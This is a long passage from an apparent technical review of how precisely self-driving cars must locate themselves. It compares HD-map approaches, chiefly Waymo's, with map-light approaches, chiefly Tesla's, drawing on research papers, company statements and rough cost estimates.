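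They propose a penalty that is zero inside the lane and grows with the distance $x$ beyond the line, as $1 - e^{-(x/\lambda)^k}$. Both $\lambda$ and $k$ depend on the speed limit and on which line the car has crossed. With their values for the fastest roads, the penalty for being 50 centimetres over the line would be about 0.001 for the outer line and 0.51 for the inner line. The penalty doubles if the gap in the next lane is half the maximum, and becomes infinite if a vehicle is alongside.

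Kusari and Saha's point about severity is sound, but the Ford calculation partly allows for it by assuming that only one failure in 100 is fatal. They also complain that the calculation treats all roads alike, though it sets different limits for freeways and local streets. Their examples of deliberate lane crossing don't show that a car can manage with a less precise position, because a car that crosses the line to pass a parked van still has to know how far over it is. They want tighter limits on sharper bends, but their formula multiplies the penalty by the ratio of the bend's radius to the minimum radius, so the penalty is higher on gentler bends. They ran no experiment and offer no replacement figure in centimetres.

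### With a person watching

A supervised car can fail more often, because the driver will catch some of its mistakes. In 2022 Reid and colleagues at the satellite-navigation company Xona Space Systems redid the calculation for such cars. Studies had found that drivers fail to take over in about 37 per cent of cases, and Reid's team assumed 40. They also lowered the safety goal from that of airlines to that of a human driver, with the person in the seat as an extra safeguard. Their calculation allowed one localisation failure in a million hours, a hundred times as many as the Ford calculation.

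They also set limits for less precise knowledge of the car's position. The table gives the largest sideways error allowed, with the limit that must be met 95 per cent of the time in brackets. Both limits include any error in the map.

| What the car must know | Freeway | Local street |
|---|---|---|
| Which road it is on | 3.19 m (1.28 m) | 2.73 m (1.09 m) |
| Which lane it is in | 1.57 m (0.63 m) | 1.26 m (0.50 m) |
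| Where it is in the lane | 0.58 m (0.23 m) | 0.29 m (0.12 m) |

A supervised car must know its position almost as precisely as a driverless one. Even with a hundred times as many failures allowed, the everyday error allowed for keeping in lane rises only from 20 to 23 centimetres on freeways and from 10 to 12 on local streets. This is because the bell curve falls so steeply that a small cut in the typical error makes huge errors far rarer. A watching driver mainly reduces how reliable the car's positioning must be, and that reliability is hard to test.

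The choice of what to measure affects the required precision much more. Identifying which lane a car is in takes about a quarter of the precision needed to keep it within that lane on a local street, and identifying which road it is on takes about a ninth.

### Lane lines instead of a map

A map-light car has the same 29 or 57 centimetres to spare, but it measures its distance from the lane lines directly.

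A car with an HD map is subject to both its own error relative to the map and the map's error relative to the road. If these errors are independent, their squares add, so splitting the 12 centimetres in the last row of the table equally allows about 8 for each. A map-light car has only the error in its measured distance to the line, so it can be more accurate where the paint is clear. Where the paint is worn, hidden or missing, as it often is in the middle of a junction, the HD map still provides a line to follow, while the map-light car has to infer one.

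The navigation map is needed only for the first two rows of the table. To follow the route, the car has to know which road it is on, and often which lane, so that it doesn't stay in a left-turn lane when it should go straight. A phone's satellite fix is too rough to meet the limits in either row, but the car can narrow down its position by comparing what it sees, or the path it has driven, with the map.

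### Placing a car on a navigation map

*HOLO* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that finds a car's position and heading using six cameras and OpenStreetMap. The network first estimates how far away each part of the images is, and uses these distances to build an overhead view of the ground around the car, 64 metres on each side. It then takes a piece of the map, 128 metres on each side, from around the car's rough satellite position. Only roads and buildings are kept, because the other details in OpenStreetMap are too inaccurate and too irregularly updated to match against a camera image. The network predicts how far the corners of the overhead view have to move for it to fit the map, repeats this six times, and calculates the car's position and heading from the result.

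Zhong and colleagues tested the network on recordings from Boston and Singapore, starting each time with a position up to 30 metres off and a heading up to 30 degrees off. Afterwards, the average position error was 3.76 metres, and the heading was about one degree off. The network placed the car within 1 metre of its true position in 30 per cent of cases, within 2 metres in 54 per cent and within 5 metres in 82 per cent. When they trained it on outlines of the drivable area, which in these recordings come from an HD map, the average position error fell to 3.37 metres.

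This is accurate enough to tell one road from another in most cases, but not to identify the lane reliably. It would fail far more often than once in a million hours. The comparison is a little harsh, because the network estimates each position without using the car's earlier ones, and because its errors include those along the road, which matter less for identifying the lane.

Much of the total error is probably along the road. *DiffVL* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a method that uses one front camera and a series of noisy satellite positions. On recordings from around Karlsruhe, the method was accurate to within 1 metre across the road in 66 per cent of cases, but along the road in only 24 per cent. Stanford's laser-based method was also less accurate along the road than across it, though its errors were smaller.

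The car's movement helps with this because turns are distinctive. Brubaker, Geiger and Urtasun, in *Map-Based Probabilistic Visual Self-Localization*, showed that a car could find itself on OpenStreetMap without a satellite signal, using only its movement as measured by two cameras. After 52 seconds of driving, its error averaged 4 metres on a map with 2,150 kilometres of road. Caballero, Garcia-Fidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *Odometer-Agnostic Drift Correction Using OpenStreetMap Lane Geometry*, shift the most recent stretch of the car's measured path onto nearby lane centre lines that run in almost the same direction. They found that the path can plausibly match several lines at junctions and where lanes run parallel, and that the map's centre lines are visibly out of place in some streets.

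A car can also combine the route with the lane lines it sees. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effective and Low-cost Lane-based Map Localization for Vehicle-Centric Route Generation*, did this with one camera, the car's speed and turning rate, and a plain route from OpenStreetMap. Their software looks for the position and heading that place the route along the middle of the lane in the image, and penalises those that disagree with the car's measured movement. It gives less weight to stretches of lane that point in a different direction from the route, such as a lane that goes straight on where the route turns right.

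The experiment measured the error in the route over the next 40 metres, as seen from the car. With simulated satellite positions up to 10 metres off in both the east-west and north-south directions, the average error was 5.78 metres. Using speed and turning rate alone reduced it to 4.73 metres, and matching the lane lines reduced it to 1.05 metres. Replacing the OpenStreetMap route with the path the car actually drove reduced it only to 0.94 metres, so the crudeness of the map added little error.

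The 1.05 metres is partly a product of the method, because the software shifts the finished route sideways so that it starts at the car, which removes any sideways error at that point. Lin and colleagues also left out 26 of 150 scenes because OpenStreetMap gave no usable route. The estimated position drifted where markings were missing for long stretches, and an error in the car's position along a straight road persisted until the next turn.

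They compared it with a network that predicts the path directly from the camera image, without a route. That network was more accurate over the first 10 metres, but at junctions it tended to predict a straight path, and its average error was 1.89 metres. It had no information about where the driver wanted to go, which a navigation map adds.

Carmakers can also add a few details to a navigation map. *B²F-Map* (2026) describes production cars that match lane markings to a map with the number and width of the lanes added, both estimated from the cars' own recordings. The software draws lanes of that width on either side of the road's centre line. This method is crude at ramps, splits and merges, where the number of lanes changes and a driver most needs to know which one to be in.

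### Precision in the training data

A map-light car may need only a rough position on the road, but training its software may require a precise one. Online mapping networks, which draw a small lane-level map around the car from its own sensors, learn from sensor data paired with the correct map. An existing HD map is one inexpensive source of those correct maps. A customer's car records images along with its estimated position and orientation, and the company pairs the images with the matching piece of the HD map. If the position or orientation is wrong, the lanes on the map don't line up with the lanes in the images.

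Blumberg, Merkert and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction*, tested how much position error a network can tolerate. They trained the same network repeatedly on a public set of American driving recordings, adding different errors to the car's position, and tested each version on correct data. The score, out of 100, is the average of three results, in which a predicted line counts as right if it lies within 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres of the true one, respectively.

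| Error added to the training positions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8 |
| Slow changes in heading, up to 0.5° | 45.7 |
| Drift up to 1 m and 0.5°, then a jump back | 43.0 |
| Drift up to 2 m and 1°, then a jump back | 38.9 |
| The same 2 m drift, in half the data only | 43.1 |
| Smooth wandering, up to 1 m | 37.8 |
| Smooth wandering, up to 2 m | 27.0 |

The drift imitates a car that loses its satellite signal, gradually misjudges its position and then recovers. Drift of up to 1 metre lowered the network's score by 2.8 points. Each drift grew steadily from zero to a random size between zero and 1 metre, so the average error was only about 25 centimetres, and the network seems less tolerant than the 1-metre limit suggests. When the drift was twice as large, the score fell by 6.9 points.

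Wandering in the estimated position did more harm because it also changes the car's apparent heading. A car on a path that weaves from side to side appears to point left and right, and Blumberg and colleagues adjusted the heading to match. A heading error of 3 degrees moves a lane line 30 metres ahead by 1.6 metres, which is more than the score's loosest threshold. In a separate test with random errors in every frame, the network scored 43.3 when heading errors stayed within 0.3 degrees and 34.0 when they reached 3 degrees. Small differences in the scores mean little, since the network did slightly better with the 0.3-degree errors than with no heading error.

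Blumberg and colleagues simulated these errors, using patterns that resembled those they knew from real cars, and trained each network only briefly. Real errors in a city can be much larger than 2 metres. With drift in half of the recordings, the network lost 2.7 points, well under half of the 6.9 it lost with drift in all of them. The researchers expect that combining several drives along the same street would remove much of the error, as it did when Stanford built its maps. A company that makes its training data this way still needs an HD map and cars that can locate themselves on it to within a few decimetres, even if the cars it sells never load that map.

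## How Waymo builds, uses and updates its maps

Waymo makes its own HD maps, and the cars that use them help keep them current. In late October 2026, Waymo extended its San Diego service north to La Jolla (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo had to map each street there before carrying passengers on it. The company has described the mapping steps in general terms, but not for any particular street.

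### From the first drive to the first passenger

To map a street, a person drives a car with Waymo's sensors down it while the lidar records the surroundings in 3D, as Waymo explained in 2020. The recording is at first a cloud of points that doesn't distinguish a kerb from a parked van, so the mapping team has to label the features that matter for driving. In 2016 Waymo gave driveways, fire hydrants and junctions as examples.

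Waymo has said little about how it does the labelling, but Sharma (2023), in *Technically Speaking*, describes the process at Motional, another developer of driverless taxis. Motional's software first labels the pixels and laser points, using models that its engineers trained on earlier cities, and deletes the points that belong to cars and pedestrians. It then lines up the data from its drives with GraphSLAM, the method the Stanford group used. To place a traffic light, the software finds the light in a camera image, projects the laser points onto the image and keeps the points that land on the light. Those points give the light's position, which the software refines as the car moves. People check the result and correct errors, such as a predicted lane divider that doesn't line up with the real one. In an internal study, one machine-learning tool cut the time people spent adding lanes, signals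 and similar details by 21 per cent.

Some labels need local knowledge. Many shops have roller doors and lowered kerbs that look like driveways, and Waymo's map has to distinguish these from real driveways, which a car could pull out of. Some lanes change direction with the time of day, as on the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo works with city officials and traffic engineers to learn the local rules. The mapping drives also produce training data for the driving software. In the Fashion District of Los Angeles, for example, the drives recorded hundreds of shop mannequins on the pavement that software could mistake for people about to cross.

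Waymo tests and verifies the map before releasing it to the fleet, but it hasn't explained what the tests consist of.

Waymo tells riders on its help pages that the car uses the map to plan its whole route before it sets off, and that the route may differ from a human driver's, for example to avoid a busy junction. According to Waymo's current description of the system, two inertial systems track the car's movement while it locates itself on the map. They check each other, and either can take over if the other fails.

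### When the street changes

When a road crew closes a lane or paints a new crosswalk, the first Waymo car to arrive detects the change by comparing its live sensor data with its map. It can adjust its driving on the spot or choose another route, and it automatically reports the change to Waymo's operations centre and to the other cars. The other cars only need a warning about a temporary lane closure, but Waymo also updates the map for a permanent change such as a new crosswalk.

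In 2020 Waymo said it had automated most of the process of updating its maps. In some cases the mapping team checks a change before the fleet receives it. This check can stop a mistaken report from reaching every car, but it also keeps the old map in use for longer. Waymo has not published how long an update takes or how many changes its cars miss.

Keeping the map current also depends on how often Waymo's cars pass. If none has driven down the street since the crew left, the map stays wrong, and the next car has to rely on live detection. During the pandemic, when cities closed streets to through traffic and extended restaurants into parking lanes, Waymo sent people out to map the changes without waiting for its cars to find them. The section on changed roads covers what happens when a car misses a change, or notices it and handles it badly.

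### What Waymo said in 2016, 2020 and 2026

Waymo has explained its maps to the public three times in some detail, with a different emphasis each time.

In 2016 Waymo emphasized the map's role in locating the car. It said its cars knew their position to within 10 centimetres without depending on satellites or on any single clue such as lane markings. That accuracy matches the Ford limit for local streets, although Waymo didn't say how often its cars achieved it. In 2020 Waymo compared the map to memory and gave more attention to road rules, such as which driver has the stop sign or what the local law is beside a Safety Zone. In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, described the map as "another input" alongside the sensors and said it helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads. He also said it gives Waymo a head start on validation, the work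 of showing that the system is safe enough to carry passengers without a driver. The earlier accounts hadn't mentioned this use.

All three accounts also make a point similar to Marc Pollefeys' argument for maps, that the software can concentrate on whatever moves or is new.

Waymo's current description still has the car determining its exact location by matching the map with live data, so the absence of the 10-centimetre figure from the 2026 account may be mostly a change of emphasis. It could also mean that the cars now depend less on the map for their position, which would fit a change in the software. If a neural network receives the map and the sensor data together, it can learn how much weight to give each, and a mistake in the map is one bad input among many. In an older design, where hand-written rules took the lanes from the map, a wrong lane could cause errors in every later step.

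### Maps inside Waymo's newer models

Waymo's research since 2025 has the map going into its models and also coming out of them.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo model that predicts how eight road users, which can include the Waymo car itself, will move over the next 11 seconds. The model receives the last five seconds of road users' movement, the recent states of the traffic lights, and the road as a set of short line segments, each with end points, a direction and a type. It receives no history for the road, so it treats the road as fixed. Line segments from a stored map or from live detection would fit this format equally well.

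Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a larger system, the Waymo Foundation Model. One part combines data from the cameras, lidar and radar. Another part, which Waymo trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. A third part uses their output to predict what other road users will do, plan the car's path and produce high-definition maps. Waymo doesn't specify whether these are the fleet's stored maps or small maps of the area around the moving car. If they are the second kind, Waymo could compare them with the stored map to detect changes.

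Most of the information inside this model is long lists of numbers that people can't interpret, but the model also produces explicit objects and road lines. Waymo uses the objects and lines for simulation, for feedback during training and for checking the car's plans while it drives. A separate program in the car, the validation layer, checks each planned path against the laws of physics and the traffic rules and can block it. To check whether a path crosses a stop line, for example, it needs the line's location.

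Waymo has also built a research model that doesn't use an HD map. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) adapted Gemini to plan a path from camera images, the car's recent movement and simple directions such as "turn left". They compared it with Wayformer and MotionLM, two models that receive a detailed road layout, traffic light states and the tracked positions of other road users, all prepared with heavy use of lidar. They measured error as the distance between the planned path and the path the car took over five seconds.

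| Model | Detailed road layout | Error |
|---|---|---|
| MotionLM | Yes | 0.696 m |
| Wayformer | Yes | 0.628 m |
| EMMA, similar training data | No | 0.681 m |
| EMMA, with a much larger training set | No | 0.610 m |
| The same, explaining its reasoning first | No | 0.543 m |

On similar data, the mapless model, EMMA, beat one of its rivals and lost to the other. It won clearly only after Hwang and colleagues trained it on 24 million more driving scenes, which the other two models didn't get. But the rivals had better inputs than a real car would, because people had prepared the road layouts by hand and the object tracking used recordings from after the moment of the prediction. The test also only compared paths on recorded drives, so a model's steering never affected what happened next. Hwang and colleagues list other obstacles to using EMMA on the road, including its heavy computing needs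 and its inability to use lidar or radar. In its notes on a 2025 talk by Hwang, the conference organiser AI Engineer points out that EMMA's design does not describe the sensors on Waymo's working taxis.

Other kinds of prior, or stored knowledge of a place, can also help a model of this kind. *PriorEye* (2026), which is not a Waymo project, added different priors to the same driving model. Two forms of HD map improved its score on a driving benchmark, but street-view pictures taken along the planned route improved it more, by 3.7 points. The method still needed the centre line of each lane on the route, which is much less than an HD map holds.

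### Why HD maps suited Waymo

Waymo runs its own taxis in a limited set of areas, so each mapped street serves many trips. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its cars give 1.4 million rides a month over a little more than 330 square miles, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), which uses Bloomberg figures. That is about 4,200 rides a month for each square mile that Waymo has to map. The cars return to the same streets every day, so Waymo gets repeated recordings of them at little extra cost.

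Owning the fleet also makes lidar affordable. The Bay Area figures work out to roughly 1,100 rides per car per month. If the extra sensors cost $10,000 per car (an illustrative figure) and the car lasted five years, they would add about 15 cents to the cost of each ride. A private buyer would pay the whole $10,000 upfront for a car that sits parked most of the day.

Responsibility is another reason Waymo uses detailed maps. In *How we've built the World's Most Experienced Urban Driver*, the company says that its system either completes the whole trip or can't do it, so it is always clear who is in control. That makes a second source of information about each stop sign worth the expense. Tesla collects its training data mostly from customers' cars, whose drivers remain legally responsible, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*.

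Google also relied on maps because it started the project in 2009, well before modern neural networks, when live detection was poor and a map made up for much of what it missed. That reason has weakened as detection has improved. Thirumalai maintains that better AI still can't replace HD maps, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Axios also observes that the safety standards Waymo recommends to the industry favour the company with the longest head start.

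### Does a known road make validation easier?

Waymo says its maps give validation a head start, which lets it offer driverless rides from the first passenger trip. It doesn't explain how the maps help, but there are two plausible ways.

Waymo can test a limited area junction by junction. Suppose an area has 1,000 junctions, each with four approaches and three ways to leave. That makes 12,000 movements, and Waymo could drive or simulate each one ten times, for a total of 120,000 runs. This would catch most faults specific to a place, such as a lane that the map connects to the wrong exit, because they would recur on almost every run there.

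A test of 120,000 runs would not catch rare faults. By the rule of three, 120,000 runs without a failure show only that failures happen less than about once in 40,000 movements. A fleet of 100 taxis, each going through 200 junctions a day, makes 40,000 movements in two days. Most rare dangers also come from other people, who do not appear on any map. Waymo (2026) built a simulator, the Waymo World Model, to create events that its cars would almost never record on real roads, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Thirumalai himself says that nothing substitutes for miles driven without a person in the car.

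Junction-by-junction testing doesn't need an HD map either. A standard navigation map also lists junctions, and any company can draw a boundary around a city.

The second way does need an HD map, or something like it. If the map records where every stop line and signal is, software can score each test run automatically. Without the map, somebody has to work out the right answer for each run. The validation layer can use the same information on every trip. But errors in the map weaken both checks. If the map is missing a stop sign, a car that obeys the map would pass the test and drive through the junction without stopping, unless live detection finds the sign.

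Waymo's accounts of entering new cities suggest that much of its validation isn't specific to particular roads. Waymo (2022) says it judged its readiness in San Francisco with methods it had developed for Arizona. Rain testing in Miami helped it serve passengers in wet weather in California and Phoenix, according to Waymo (2023). *Safe, Routine, Ready* (Waymo, 2025) says that in each new city the company compares the system's driving with a proven baseline, looks for local differences and adjusts the software, and that it finds fewer differences each time. The decline could mean that the driving software now copes with most streets, so the map matters less, or that the map accounts for the local differences, so the software doesn't have to handle them. Telling these apart would take a comparison of validation with and without the map, which Waymo doesn't appear to have published.

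So the argument holds for faults tied to a place and for scoring tests with few resources, but it is much weaker for the rare events that determine whether a driverless car is safe.

### How large the service is

On 1 September 2026 Waymo began carrying public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that this brought the service to 14 cities, and that tens of thousands of people had signed up in the three new ones. The figures below are for that date and come from the table that Herger reproduces.

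| Area | Cars | Square miles |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 60 |
| San Antonio | dozens | over 60 |
| Denver | dozens | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 |
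| San Diego, Tampa | dozens in each | 50 each |

These add up to at least 1,590 square miles. In late October Waymo announced nearly 250 more across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, for a total of about 1,840. The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026) reported on 17 November that the San Diego area had grown by 80 per cent, but it names the same districts as Lambert, so it is probably describing the October expansion. Waymo serves about 0.05 per cent of the roughly 3.5 million square miles of land in the United States, although few people live on most of the rest.

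The fleet can detect a change sooner where it has more cars per square mile. Los Angeles had about seven and Phoenix between one and two, so it will probably take longer for a Waymo car to reach a new crosswalk in Phoenix.

### How long mapping takes

Waymo doesn't appear to have published how long it takes to map a city, and many of the figures in circulation have no source. The best figure from a developer is Motional's. In 2023 Sharma wrote that making an HD map of a mid-sized American city could take months, and that Motional hoped to reduce the work from weeks to days.

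Driving the roads is probably the quick part of mapping a service area. An area of 50 square miles with 20 miles of road per square mile has 1,000 miles of road, so covering each road twice in each direction takes 4,000 miles of driving. At 12 mph, ten cars working eight hours a day would finish in a little over four days. Labelling and checking take the rest of the time, and software can shorten both.

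Waymo's launch dates put an upper limit on how long it takes to map a city. Fast Company's *Waymo's robotaxi service goes fully autonomous in 5 more US cities* (2025) reports that Waymo began supervised driving in most of its next five cities in late May 2025 and announced driverless operation in all five in November, initially with only employees as passengers. In most of these cities, mapping, testing, adjusting the software and setting up depots therefore took about six months together. In San Diego, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), driverless cars were about to start running with employees on board in July 2026. The first public riders followed in September, anyone could order a ride by 14 October, and La Jolla was added about two weeks later. Adding a district to a city where Waymo already operates can evidently be much faster than adding a new city.

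### The reply that the service stops where the map stops

*Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the usual criticisms of HD maps. Making them is expensive and takes a lot of human work, and keeping them current is even harder because nobody has a reliable way to detect every local change. The researchers had this problem on their own campus, where new roads had opened during construction and they had no correct map of them. A service that needs HD maps can't drive outside the mapped area, however good its software is.

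Today, a Waymo passenger in La Jolla can't ride to a town that Waymo hasn't mapped, but a missing map often isn't what limits where Waymo offers rides. Waymo said in 2020 that it had mapped in more than 25 American cities, and six years later it carried passengers in 14. It had been driving in San Francisco since 2009, long before it offered rides there. The difficulty of the driving itself most likely held it back in those places.

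Permits also used to limit where Waymo could operate. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* that California's regulators finished approving its service in August 2026 for the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Waymo said it would expand gradually, so its permits now cover far more land than its cars do. Tesla's driverless taxis are also limited to set areas, though they don't use HD maps. Lambert puts Tesla's area in Houston at about 250 square miles in late October, five times the size of Waymo's there in September.

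The critics' point is stronger for cars that people buy. Their owners expect to drive anywhere, and the United States has about four million miles of public road, much of it with little traffic. Surveying a country lane that a few such cars use each week would cost as much per mile as surveying a street in San Francisco, and far fewer cars would pass to detect changes.

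## Tesla's turns for and against maps, 2015 to 2026

Tesla sells its cars to private owners, most of whom would have no use for a map that covered only a few cities. Even so, the company began by making a detailed map.

### A map made by customers

In October 2015 Tesla released Autopilot, which steered within a lane and changed lanes under the driver's supervision. The cars had one forward camera, a radar and 12 short-range sensors. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that ordinary navigation data was too coarse for steering and changing lanes, so Tesla had started building high-precision maps with 100 times the detail. Most of the map data came from customers' driving and some from employees in research cars, according to *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015). Musk thought Tesla might later sell the data to other carmakers. He also called lidar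 overkill for Autopilot.

Where lane markings were missing, the maps let a Tesla follow the path that earlier drivers had recorded by satellite positioning, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla To Map Roads With Cloud Technology* (2015). Musk saw this mass data collection as Tesla's advantage over other carmakers. Quartz replied that Tesla planned to build only about 50,000 cars that year, while Apple and Google could potentially track hundreds of millions of phones.

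Combining many drives can produce a much more accurate map than a single satellite fix allows. If each drive is off by 5 metres in a random direction, the average of 100 drives is off by about half a metre, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number of drives. Errors from signals reflecting off a tall building don't average out, because they shift the fixes from every drive the same way. But a customer's car also has to find its place on the finished map, and its satellite fix is still off by 5 metres. Stanford and Google solved that problem with lidar, which Tesla's cars didn't have.

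In 2016 Tesla began using stored locations to prevent needless braking, which required much less precision. A radar can mistake a sign above a dip in the road for an obstacle in the car's path. When several Teslas had driven safely past such an object, the company added its location to a list, and other cars would no longer brake hard for it.

### Musk's change of mind

At an investor event in April 2019, Musk said that Tesla had tried high-precision lane lines and realised it was a mistake. He argued that if a car needs the map, it fails when the road changes, and if it can drive without the map, making one is a waste of time.

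*Tesla also dismisses high-precision maps, again in disagreement with most teams* (Templeton, 2019) quotes Musk calling these maps a "really bad idea". It also gives the other developers' usual answer, which is that a car able to drive without a map can also make one, and that a record of the road is useful as long as the car can cope when the road has changed.

Templeton has the stronger argument, because Musk's dilemma leaves out a car that can drive without the map but drives better with it. People who know a town drive through it more easily than visitors do, and they can still drive there after a stop line is moved. Musk's complaint was fairer as a criticism of the rule-based software of the time.

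Tesla never completely gave up stored information about places. *Tesla will build its own maps using driving data from the fleet* reports that Musk said Smart Summon, which lets a parked car drive itself to its owner, would use satellite points recorded by Teslas that had already been at the same location. He had rejected maps that give the car the exact position of the lane.

### Karpathy's argument about scale

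Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, made the fullest case against HD maps at a research workshop in June 2020. He showed a Tesla and a Waymo car making the same turn and said the decisions behind the two turns were completely different. The Waymo car was "on rails", because its map already held the path through the junction and the position of every relevant traffic light. Tesla's software had to handle each junction as if the car had never been there.

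Karpathy accepted that Tesla had chosen the harder problem, but argued that a solution would work in millions of cars at once. He said lidar maps on that scale would be extremely expensive to build, and it would be extremely difficult to detect changes and keep the maps up to date. He added that Tesla did build maps and combine them with vision, but they weren't accurate to the centimetre, so the cars couldn't rely on them to navigate, according to Electrek's *Tesla admits its approach to self-driving is harder* (2020). He repeated the argument in 2021.

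A rough estimate suggests that Tesla could afford to map America's public roads once. Driving all four million miles twice in each direction takes 16 million miles. At an average of 25 mph that is 640,000 hours, or 200 days for 400 cars working eight hours a day. If a car and its driver cost $60 an hour, the driving costs about $38 million. Having people spend two hours checking each mile at $30 an hour adds $240 million. These rates are invented, and a real survey could easily cost several times as much, but Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026 alone (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*).

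Driving every road once in each direction to keep the map current covers 8 million miles and costs about $19 million at the same rates. Doing that weekly costs $1 billion a year, and doing it daily costs $7 billion, not including the cost of correcting lanes in the map.

| Job | Miles driven | Cost at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| First survey, two passes each way | 16 million | $38 million |
| Check every road weekly | 416 million a year | $1 billion a year |
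| Check every road daily | 2.9 billion a year | $7 billion a year |

So Karpathy was right about maintenance, at least for a company that has to send out survey cars. But Tesla's customers already drive the roads at their own expense. If a million of them in the United States drive 30 miles a day each, they cover 30 million miles. Local roads make up roughly 70 per cent of the network's length and carry only about 15 per cent of its traffic, but the customers would still drive the average local road a little less than once a day in each direction. Some lanes would go weeks without a visit, but no survey fleet could come close to this coverage at the same cost.

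Customers' cars have no lidar. Karpathy's argument is therefore strong against centimetre-accurate lidar maps of the whole country, but much weaker against a coarser map that ordinary cars keep up to date with their cameras. Tesla announced a map of roughly this coarser kind six years later.

### From eight cameras to one overhead view

Without an HD map, Tesla's software had to detect lanes as the car drove. The company explained its design at its public AI Day presentations in August 2021 and September 2022.

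An older version of Tesla's software looked for lane lines in each camera's image separately and then projected them onto the ground. This works badly at a distance, because a small error in the road's assumed height becomes a large error in the line's position. For example, a camera 1.4 metres above the road might see a lane line 50 metres ahead, where the road is 30 centimetres higher than the software assumes. The line of sight would continue past the true point and meet the assumed flat ground almost 64 metres ahead. A lane line 1.8 metres to the side would then appear to be 2.3 metres to the side. Another camera at a different angle would put the same line somewhere else, and a program would have to reconcile the two positions.

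In the 2021 design, one neural network takes in the images from all eight cameras together. Its first layers turn each patch of each image into a list of numbers, called features, that describe what the patch contains. The network then fills in a grid of the ground around the car as seen from above. For each cell $c$ of the grid it calculates

$$b_c=\sum_p w_{c,p}\,v_p ,\qquad \sum_p w_{c,p}=1$$

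where $v_p$ holds the features of image patch $p$, from any camera, and $w_{c,p}$ is the weight that the network gives to that patch when it fills in the cell. The network learns the weights during training. It can learn, for example, that a cell just ahead and to the left depends on the bottom of one image and the edge of another, and that the weights should shift when the road climbs. Engineers call the result a bird's-eye view. Separate output layers, known as heads, then read kerbs, lane lines and other objects from the same grid.

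The network also needs a memory. A car might drive over an arrow marking a left-turn lane, then wait for a minute at a red light behind a lorry, with the arrow no longer visible to its cameras. Tesla's 2021 network kept recent features in two queues, one adding an entry about every 27 milliseconds and the other every metre travelled. If each queue held 50 entries (an illustrative number), the timed one would reach back only 1.35 seconds and would lose the arrow almost at once. The distance-based one would reach back 50 metres, however long the car waited.

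In November 2026 the US patent office granted Tesla a patent on a method of this kind, filed in August 2022. The first claim describes live detection, although Nebula's *Tesla patents method to build 3D maps of roads using camera data* makes it sound like a stored map. A processor in the car takes images from several cameras, projects their features into a bird's-eye view, stores them in a queue, and combines them to produce a picture of the fixed objects around the car. The queue updates after the car has moved a certain distance, which is shorter in slow traffic and longer in fast traffic. With 50 entries spaced 3 metres apart, the queue would cover 150 metres of motorway. The claimed method doesn't save the picture for the next car or the next trip, so the patent is poor evidence that Tesla was moving towards HD maps.

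### Lanes written like a sentence

A car can't cross a junction by following lane lines alone, because they often aren't painted across it. The car has to know which lane on the near side leads to which lane on the far side, and an HD map would store that connection.

Tesla's 2022 design predicted these connections with the kind of network that language models use. It wrote out the lanes as a sequence of points, one at a time, and each new point depended on those before it. For every point it gave a position, first roughly and then more exactly, a type, and the curve joining it to an earlier point. A lane from which cars may go straight on or turn right might come out like this:

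| Step | Where the point lies | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m before the junction | Start of a lane |
| 2 | At the stop line | Continues from point 1 |
| 3 | Far side of the junction | Continues from point 2 |
| 4 | Side street on the right | Forks from point 2 |
| 5 | – | End of the sequence |

The advantage is that the network outputs lanes that are already connected. If it had only marked the pixels that belong to lanes, another program would have had to work out which marked strips join up, which is hard in the middle of a junction where several paths cross.

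This network also took in a coarse map. Tesla's engineers said that it wasn't an HD map but that it gave useful hints, such as how many lanes a road has and how lanes connect inside junctions. So even when Tesla was most opposed to maps, its cars had some prior information about lanes. If the cameras' view of a junction was blocked and the map showed three lanes on the far side, that could help the network predict three. A wrong lane count could have misled the network, but it couldn't have moved the car's path the way a misplaced lane on an HD map can.

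### Maps that Tesla doesn't have to maintain

To train the network, Tesla needed a great many examples with the correct lanes already marked. According to Electrek, only a few dozen people worked on Tesla's neural networks in 2020, while a "huge" team did the labelling.

By 2021 Tesla was making many of the labels with software. The software aligned recordings from several cars that had driven through the same place and reconstructed the road surface in 3D. Someone could label a lane once in the reconstruction, and the software would copy the label into every image from every car. Ashok Elluswamy, who later took over Tesla's AI work, stressed that these reconstructions weren't HD maps for driving. Tesla didn't have to update a reconstruction when the road changed, because it only had to match the road on the day the cars recorded it.

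A separate Tesla patent is a better candidate for a patent on camera-built maps than the one with the misleading headline. According to Not Tesla App's *How Tesla Will Automate Data Labeling for FSD*, the system combines data from multiple Teslas into a highly accurate 3D map with roads and lane markings, then uses the map to label new data automatically. The patent shows that Tesla could build detailed maps from its customers' recordings and, for years, used them in training and not in the car.

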